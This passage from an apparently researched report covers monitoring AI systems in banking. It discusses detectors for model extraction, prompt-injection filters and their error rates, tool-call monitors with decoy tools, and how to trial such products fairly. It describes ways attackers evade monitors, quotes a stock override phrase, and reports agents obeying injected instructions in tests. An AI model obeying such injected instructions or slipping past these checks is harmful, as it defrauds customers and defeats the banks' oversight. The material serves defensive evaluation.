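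However, attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. Khilar found no reliable detector when attackers made up 2.5% or less. The payment company in HiddenLayer's case study has more than 50 million users, so 50 attackers would be about one in a million.

Honest groups can also look like attackers. When simulated teams used ten accounts to test the chatbot on a set of maths questions, the three versions raised alarms in 87% to 100% of weeks. An insurer would probably get similar false alarms from brokers and price comparison sites.

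Some attackers can use real customers' queries instead of inventing their own. Khilar cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic about a service that forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six requests per account per day. If forwarded requests look just like those of ordinary users, a monitor that examines only the queries cannot tell them apart. A price comparison site could similarly train a copy of an insurer's pricing model on quotes for real customers.

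Comparing queries across all accounts also creates a privacy problem, as *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out. If a monitor rejects a query because it resembles an earlier one, the sender may learn that someone else submitted something similar.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can practise on it without sending the bank anything. The bank's monitor might then receive only one payment, for €674 from a known device, and the payment would score just under the toy model's threshold. If the attacker had similar data from elsewhere, he may also have made the copy without querying the bank's model.

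If many thieves used the same trick, the bank might notice more payments with scores just below the threshold. But a company with 5 billion transactions a year handles about 13.7 million a day. If 1% of them normally score in that range, the daily count is about 137,000 and varies by about 370 through chance. Three hundred fraudulent payments in a day would not stand out in that total, but they might if the bank counted payments separately for each shop.

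### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose 5,000 of the company's 5 billion yearly transactions are attack queries, and its detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is much lower than most of the rates above. The detector would raise 4,500 true alarms and about 5 million false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

The share of alarms that are real is

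share = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of queries that are attacks, t is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Because π is only one in a million here, f matters far more than t. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add 500 true alarms and leave 5 million false ones.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
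| 0.1% | 4,500 | About 5 million | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 4,500 | About 500,000 | 0.9% |
| One in a million | 4,500 | About 5,000 | 47% |

None of the studies above shows that a detector can achieve one false alarm per million. PRADA raised no false alarms in the tests by Schwarzer and colleagues, but those tests included only 200 harmless queries, so its true rate could still be about 1.5%.

Raising one alarm per customer instead of one per transaction would reduce the work. If 50 attackers each send 100 queries, and the detector has the same error rates per customer as it had per transaction, it would raise 45 true alarms and 50,000 false ones. That is about 137 alarms a day, which a team could investigate. Still only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, because attackers are as rare among customers as their queries were among transactions.

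The company could instead run the detector only on payments that customers later dispute. If a million disputes include 1,000 payments in which thieves deliberately evaded the model, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 47% of its alarms would be real. These alarms would come too late to stop the first payments, but they could reveal a method that thieves are still using.

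### Filters for chatbots and agents

A bank can monitor a language model with a guardrail, which estimates how likely a piece of text is to contain an attack and blocks the text if that probability exceeds a threshold. The bank can apply guardrails to customers' messages, documents that an agent reads and the model's replies.

The simplest filters look for fixed patterns, such as "ignore your previous instructions". In a test in *CAITLYN* (2026), they did not protect one agent, as attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time without the filter and 17.6% with it. A language model acting as judge stopped all the attacks in that test, but in another test it wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless cases.

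The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested the same judge with four sets of instructions. With one set, it caught 11% of the attacks hidden in outside text and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. With another, it caught 93% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

Most dedicated filters are smaller models trained on examples of attacks. The table shows results for five of them. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* used hidden instructions that take effect only when a trigger occurs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) included harmless prompts that contain attack-like language.

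| Filter | Test | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | *When Benchmarks Lie*, hidden instructions | 8% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | *When Benchmarks Lie*, all attacks | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | 52.7% | 1% |
| PIGuard | *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | 40.5% | 1% |
| LLM Guard | *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* | 0% | 1% |

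The tests used different attacks, so the table is not a ranking. In the two tests other than *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the researchers also promoted their own detectors, which did better than some of these filters. Even so, the best detection rate was only about half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At these rates, if an agent read 10,000 texts including ten attacks, Prompt Guard 2 would catch about five attacks and wrongly flag about 100 harmless texts.

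A filter that works on ordinary text may fail on the records that a banking agent reads. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless e-mails, but 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, the simulated software described earlier, and 66.9% in another set of agent tests. A typical false alarm was a message confirming a password change. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0% of the same AgentDojo results.

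The more results an agent reads during a task, the more likely a false alarm becomes, and a single one can stop the task. If the filter checks n results and wrongly flags each with probability f, the chance of stopping an honest task is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, or almost 10% when f = 1% and n = 10. The study estimates that, in AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1% of honest tasks and PIGuard would stop 59.8%.

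There is less evidence about commercial filters. *GenAI Guardrails*, by the consultancy Wavestone, found that the filters built into Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services performed similarly and blocked most common attacks, but it gives no rates. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) tested commercial filters on 80,000 Dutch-language prompts. Cisco AI Defense did best, with an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, so it doesn't show how many honest customers a filter would block.

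*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested whether filters recognise requests that break the EU's AI Act, which is a different task from recognising attacks. The average F1 scores were 0.283 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail and 0.002 for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. A bank should not assume that a general content filter can enforce its legal rules.

Filters that check a language model's replies may look more accurate than they are. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, found that these filters raised few false alarms, largely because the models rarely gave harmful replies to harmless prompts. It warned that the filters may not reliably catch a harmful reply when the model's own safeguards fail.

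Delay is usually a smaller problem than false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 took about 31 milliseconds per short document on a laptop in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. The supplier of another filter, Gate AI, reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds, but 5% of requests took longer than 571 milliseconds (*Gate AI*, 2026). If an agent needed ten checks, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one took that long. A customer typing to a chatbot might not notice a half-second delay, but it could matter for a card payment.

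Detection rates generally fall when attackers can see how a filter responds and adapt to it, sometimes to almost nothing.

### Checking what the agent does

A monitor can also check an agent's tool calls, whatever text led to them. A simple example is the check described earlier of a claim payment's payee and amount. This check supplements limits on the agent's permissions.

*AgentShield* (2026) combines checks on the details of each tool call with decoy tools that no legitimate task needs. A bank might add a fake tool called "export all customers" and raise an alarm whenever the agent tries to use it. With GPT-4o-mini, the checks on details raised 120 alarms and the decoy tools raised 15.

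AgentShield raised alarms on only 26% to 37% of attempted attacks, but the agents ignored many of the attacks it missed. On commercial models, it detected 91% to 100% of the attacks that the agents obeyed. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, though the actual rate could still be about 0.6%, or 60 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. The researchers were testing their own product.

Giskard Guards inspects tool calls because a harmlessly worded request can lead to an unauthorised action. In Tech.eu's example, a user asks an agent to delete a budget draft but may not have permission to delete the file. Guards combines very fast detectors with slower ones that consider more context. Depending on the detector, it can block a response, notify developers or only record what happened.

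Rivera Campos and Combessie explain that companies using Guards write its rules as code. A bank can therefore record every change to a rule and return to an older version if a new one blocks honest customers. The launch announcement includes no test results, so it does not show how often the detectors make mistakes.

HiddenLayer added similar features to its runtime product in March 2026. HiddenLayer (2026) says security staff can reconstruct an agent's session, search for the same behaviour in other sessions and turn what they find into a rule. For example, an investigator who finds that an invoice made a claims agent look up an unrelated customer could search for other claims where this happened, then block such lookups. HiddenLayer's announcement does not give detection or false-positive rates either.

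### Blocking, delaying or reviewing

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real. Blocking is worthwhile if

P × L > (1 − P) × C

where P is the share of alarms that are real, L is the loss that blocking an attack prevents and C is the cost of blocking an honest customer. Suppose each attack would cost the payment company €500. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, blocking makes sense only if refusing an honest payment costs less than about €0.45. With one false alarm per million, it makes sense up to about €450.

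| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The payment or request fails | Tells the attacker that this attempt did not work |
| Delay | A wait, which can make a shop purchase fail | Does little unless someone uses the time to check |
| Human review before payment | A longer wait, and perhaps a phone call | Needs enough staff |
| Human review after payment | Usually none | The first fraud may succeed |

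At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, automatic blocking would refuse about 5 million honest payments a year, or one for every ten of the company's 50 million customers. If staff instead spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, they would need about 417,000 hours a year, or roughly 260 full-time employees. At one false alarm per million payments, they would need about 417 hours a year.

A delay suits a bank transfer better than a purchase in a shop, where the customer is waiting at the till. The bank can also ask the customer to confirm the payment in its app, which takes a few seconds. This stops a thief who has only the card, but not one who also controls the customer's phone.

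HiddenLayer's product can also slow down a requester or change the scores it returns, according to Avendano. Slowing down a broker that requests thousands of quotes does little harm to honest customers if the monitor is wrong. Changing a score is riskier, because a wrongly flagged applicant could receive an incorrect price or credit decision.

A bank could match its response to a chatbot alarm to the risk. If a filter flags a customer's question about a stolen card, the chatbot could still answer with its payment tools switched off. If a rule detects that the chatbot is about to pay an unknown account, the software should stop the payment before anyone investigates. A new filter could at first only record its alarms, so that staff can count how many honest customers it would have blocked.

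## What do customers report, and how could a bank test a product fairly?

A bank considering a monitor or a testing service will probably want to know how it worked at a similar firm. In July 2024, HiddenLayer published a case study of its work for one such firm, the unnamed payment company with 5 billion transactions a year mentioned in the previous section.

### HiddenLayer's test of a fraud model

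The company hired HiddenLayer to attack the models it uses to stop fraudulent payments. HiddenLayer's team aimed to find features that an attacker could influence and that might make a payment look legitimate. The team would then take payments that the models had classified as fraudulent and try to get them through by changing as few features as possible. In mathematical terms, the goal is to

minimise the number of features that differ between x and x′, subject to p(x′) < τ.

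The attack that needs the fewest changes may not be the one that costs the thief least. In the earlier toy model, a thief who changes only the amount gives up €601 of spending. If he also uses a known device and buys in the customer's country, he gives up only €26, plus the cost of the device. Ranking weaknesses by the number of changes would put the less profitable attack first. HiddenLayer does not explain how it ranked the weaknesses it found, so a bank that orders a similar test should ask for a ranking in euros.

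The main result HiddenLayer reports is a prioritised list of weaknesses, which the client could use to decide what to fix first. HiddenLayer does not report how many weaknesses it found or whether the client fixed any. It also gives no attack success rate before or after the work, no false-positive rate and no estimate of losses avoided. If it had reported, for example, that 400 of 1,000 altered fraudulent transactions passed before the fixes and 100 afterwards, with no increase in false alarms, another bank could have learned a lot, especially if the second test had included new attacks.

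HiddenLayer mentions "millions of dollars of potential losses annually", but this refers to what attackers might take, not to what the client saved. For a company with 5 billion transactions, $5 million a year is a tenth of a cent per transaction. Even a real saving of that size might be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation in fraud.

It is also unclear how much the client used HiddenLayer's monitoring software. On its website, HiddenLayer writes that monitoring allowed the client to flag and block suspected attacks. In a PDF version of the same case study, it writes that monitoring "may help" to do this, which sounds more like a recommendation. Both versions end with praise from a customer but don't give the customer's name or job title.

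### Other customers' accounts

In August 2026, HiddenLayer published a case study about an unnamed global insurer that installed a gateway to inspect every prompt and reply passing between its employees and their AI tools. HiddenLayer claims that the gateway "significantly reduced" the risk of exposing sensitive data without a meaningful delay, but gives no figures for either. The insurer previously had no consistent way to monitor what employees shared with AI tools, so it probably had no count of earlier leaks to compare with. The gateway could stop an employee from pasting a policyholder's medical record into a chatbot, but the case study does not describe any protection for the insurer's pricing models.

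Rival security companies publish similar stories. Darktrace's *US Automotive Finance Provider* describes an unnamed lender that can now see each employee's AI use. Cranium's *A leading global financial services organization improves vendor AI security and compliance* describes an unnamed client that wanted to know how its suppliers use AI. A firm needs this information, but it could see all of its AI traffic and still fail to recognise an attack.

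In a testimonial on HiddenLayer's website, an anonymous "Fortune 500 Bank" says approvingly that it installed the product quickly and needed little help from outside consultants. The US Department of Defense is more specific, reporting that after a year with HiddenLayer's model scanner, one of its teams had access to thousands of pretrained models instead of a handful. The team benefited, but a scanner that approved every file would have given it the same access. None of the seven people quoted on HiddenLayer's page for financial firms mentions an attack that the product stopped.

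The public evidence for Giskard is similar. In Startup To Follow's *Giskard AI*, a developer at the tyre maker Michelin praises Giskard's testing tools for fitting easily into his team's work. FeaturedCustomers, a website that collects reviews, lists four testimonials for Giskard and no case studies. BNP Paribas's chief data officer and Giskard's chief technology officer spoke on the same panel in 2024, according to Artefact, the consultancy that organised the event. The panel suggests contact between the two companies but provides little evidence of how well Giskard's tests work.

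### Tests by outsiders

The most relevant public programme is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, launched in February 2025. TechNode Global reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testers. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, every application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside party had to test it.

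Standard Chartered, a global bank, took part in the pilot with a tool that drafts personalised e-mails to clients, using their data and the bank's market views. PwC UK reports that PwC tested the tool independently. The pilot focused on whether applications were reliable, so PwC's test is evidence about the bank's own tool, not about a product that protects it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, its draft guidelines include vulnerability to attack among four risks to test, so later tests may cover security more fully.

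Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a similar programme with Advai, a company that tests AI systems. The eight firms in the second group include Barclays, UBS and the insurer Scottish Widows, and their applications include payments by agents and money-laundering detection (FCA, 2026). The trials involve real customers in a controlled setting, according to Retail Banker International (2026). The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

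The FCA has also found that some financial firms relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The firms remain accountable for services they outsource, so a supplier's case study would be a poor defence if something went wrong.

The table ranks the evidence by who judged the result and how closely it measured protection from attacks.

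| Evidence | Who judged the result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Academic tests of free scanners and filters | Researchers, some of whom had built rival tools | Attacks missed and false alarms in a laboratory |
| Singapore's test of Standard Chartered's tool | An outside tester | Reliability of the bank's tool |
| HiddenLayer's fraud case study | The supplier | A list of weaknesses |
| US Department of Defense testimonial | A named customer, quoted by the supplier | Number of models available |
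| Case studies of the insurer and the car-finance lender | The suppliers | Visibility of AI use |
| Michelin testimonial | A named customer | Ease of use |

No named bank or insurer appears to have published figures for how many attacks one of these products stopped.

### Why awards and customer numbers do not measure protection

HiddenLayer won a "Most Innovative Startup" award at RSA, a large security conference. Austin Startups reports that a panel of judges chose it. Judges can recognise a new idea, but its novelty doesn't show how well it works.

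In June 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that it had become "Awardable" on a marketplace for US defence buyers. This status makes it easier for the Department of Defense to give the company a contract, but it is not a contract. The marketplace consists of pitch videos that assessors have scored, so the status does not show that anyone has attacked a system the product was protecting.

Customer numbers are also weak evidence, even if no customer reports a successful attack. Suppose a supplier has 50 customers, and each has a 2% chance of an attack on its models in a given year. The chance that none is attacked is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a useless product could easily have a perfect record for a year. Customers may also remain satisfied after an attack, because a monitor that misses it raises no alarm.

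### How to design a fair trial

Before trialling a monitor for its card-fraud model, a bank should write down which attackers the monitor has to stop. For example, each attacker might have ten stolen cards, see only whether a payment goes through, and be able to change the amount, time, shop and device. The attacker would succeed by spending at least €200 before the monitor raises an alarm. The bank should also decide before the trial what result would justify buying the product, so that neither it nor the vendor can change the standard afterwards.

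The supplier should set up the product itself, because a poor result means little if the bank's staff configured it badly. The bank can provide a month of ordinary payments and some sample attacks for tuning. After that, the settings should stay fixed, and the supplier should not see the test attacks or know when they will arrive. Otherwise, the supplier could write a rule for each attack or have extra staff watch the alerts. To be fair to the supplier, an independent fraud expert should remove any test payments that no thief could make before the test begins.

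The attackers should learn whatever a real thief would learn from each attempt and be free to change their methods. A filter that stops every fixed attack may still miss reworded ones, as happened in the *AutoDojo* tests. According to its *Securing AI Agents*, HiddenLayer has held contests at security conferences in which thousands of researchers tried to get past its protections. Such contests are a good source of inventive attacks, but HiddenLayer does not report how many succeeded.

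Test attacks can't measure how often the product would disturb honest customers, so the bank should also run it on live payments and record what it would have stopped, without letting it block anything. HiddenLayer recommends starting with this observe-only mode for agents. Because attackers can adapt to refusals only if the product actually blocks them, the bank also needs a separate copy of its payment system, with blocking switched on, for the test attacks.

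The bank should still run a few test attacks on the live system, using its own cards, to check that the monitor works at real traffic volumes. It has to keep these payments out of its training data. If it labelled them as legitimate because no customer disputed them, it would poison its own model.

### Comparing the product with cheap controls

The bank should compare the product with its existing controls and with the best inexpensive alternative. For a fraud monitor, that alternative might be a limit on failed payments per card and device. For a model scanner, it might be a rule that staff may download only safetensors files. The scanner trial would also count how many useful models each option blocks. For a claims agent, the alternative might be a check of the payee's account.

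In the invented results below, 300 attackers try to get past each version of the payment system.

| Result | Existing controls | With a rate limit | With a rate limit and the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who succeed | 120 | 45 | 30 |
| Honest payments stopped per million | 2,000 | 2,050 | 2,550 |
| Longest delay for 99% of payments | 80 ms | 81 ms | 140 ms |
| Staff time per week | 100 hours | 102 hours | 122 hours |

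Of the 90 attackers stopped, the rate limit accounts for 75 and the product for only 15. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the number of successful attackers fell by 75%, from 120 to 30. The product also stops 500 more legitimate payments per million and takes 20 more hours of staff time a week.

The bank can put these results into one sum:

net saving = A × (s₀ − s₁) × L − cost of false alarms − staff costs − licence fee

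A is the number of attackers per year, s₀ and s₁ are their success rates without and with the product, and L is the loss from each successful attacker. If L is €500 and the product lowers the success rate from 15% to 10%, it saves an average of €25 per attacker.

If the bank handles 20 million payments a year, the product stops an extra 10,000 honest payments, which costs €20,000 at €2 each. The extra staff time costs €52,000 at €50 an hour, and the licence costs €100,000. The bank would recover the total of €172,000 only if it faced at least 6,880 attackers a year.

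The bank probably does not know A, but it may be able to judge whether 6,880 is plausible. Incident reports might eventually provide better figures. The FCA wants them to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### How many attacks does the trial need?

If a product misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

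p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks tested, with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the product misses one attack, the bank needs about 473 attacks instead of 300 to keep the bound at 1%.

The attacks also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 hidden instructions and makes ten small variations of each, the product may catch or miss all ten variations of an instruction. In the worst case, the 300 attacks provide no more information than 30, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Attackers who share their discoveries cause the same problem, so the bank should keep attackers apart or count each team as one attacker.

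The result applies only to the kind of attack tested. A monitor that catches 300 thieves with faked devices might miss someone who copies the model through many accounts. To test five kinds of attack and be 95% confident that all five miss rates are below 1%, the bank would need to run about 458 attacks of each kind, or 2,290 in total, and the monitor would have to catch every one.

Comparing two options may require more attacks than testing one. In the example above, the product lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the bank would need about 700 attackers for each option.

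False alarms are easier to count, because honest payments are plentiful. Three million payments without a false alarm would put the upper bound on the false alarm rate at one per million. The company in HiddenLayer's case study handles that many payments in about five hours. The trial should still last several months, since spending changes around paydays and holidays and customers take time to dispute frauds. Investigators also have to check the alarms, because some may be real attacks.

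Most of the work in a test is preparing the attacks and checking their outcomes. According to Singapore EDB, human experts were essential at every stage of the Singapore pilot, from designing tests to interpreting results. If each attack takes an expert an hour, 300 attacks take about eight working weeks, and 2,290 take more than a year.

Small banks could share the work if their contracts let them exchange results. If five banks each ran 60 attacks on the same product, with the same settings and rules, they would have 300 results. If the product caught every attack, the 1% bound would apply to the average miss rate across the five banks. Each bank's own 60 attacks would support a bound of only about 5%, so a bank with unusual customers or systems should run more.
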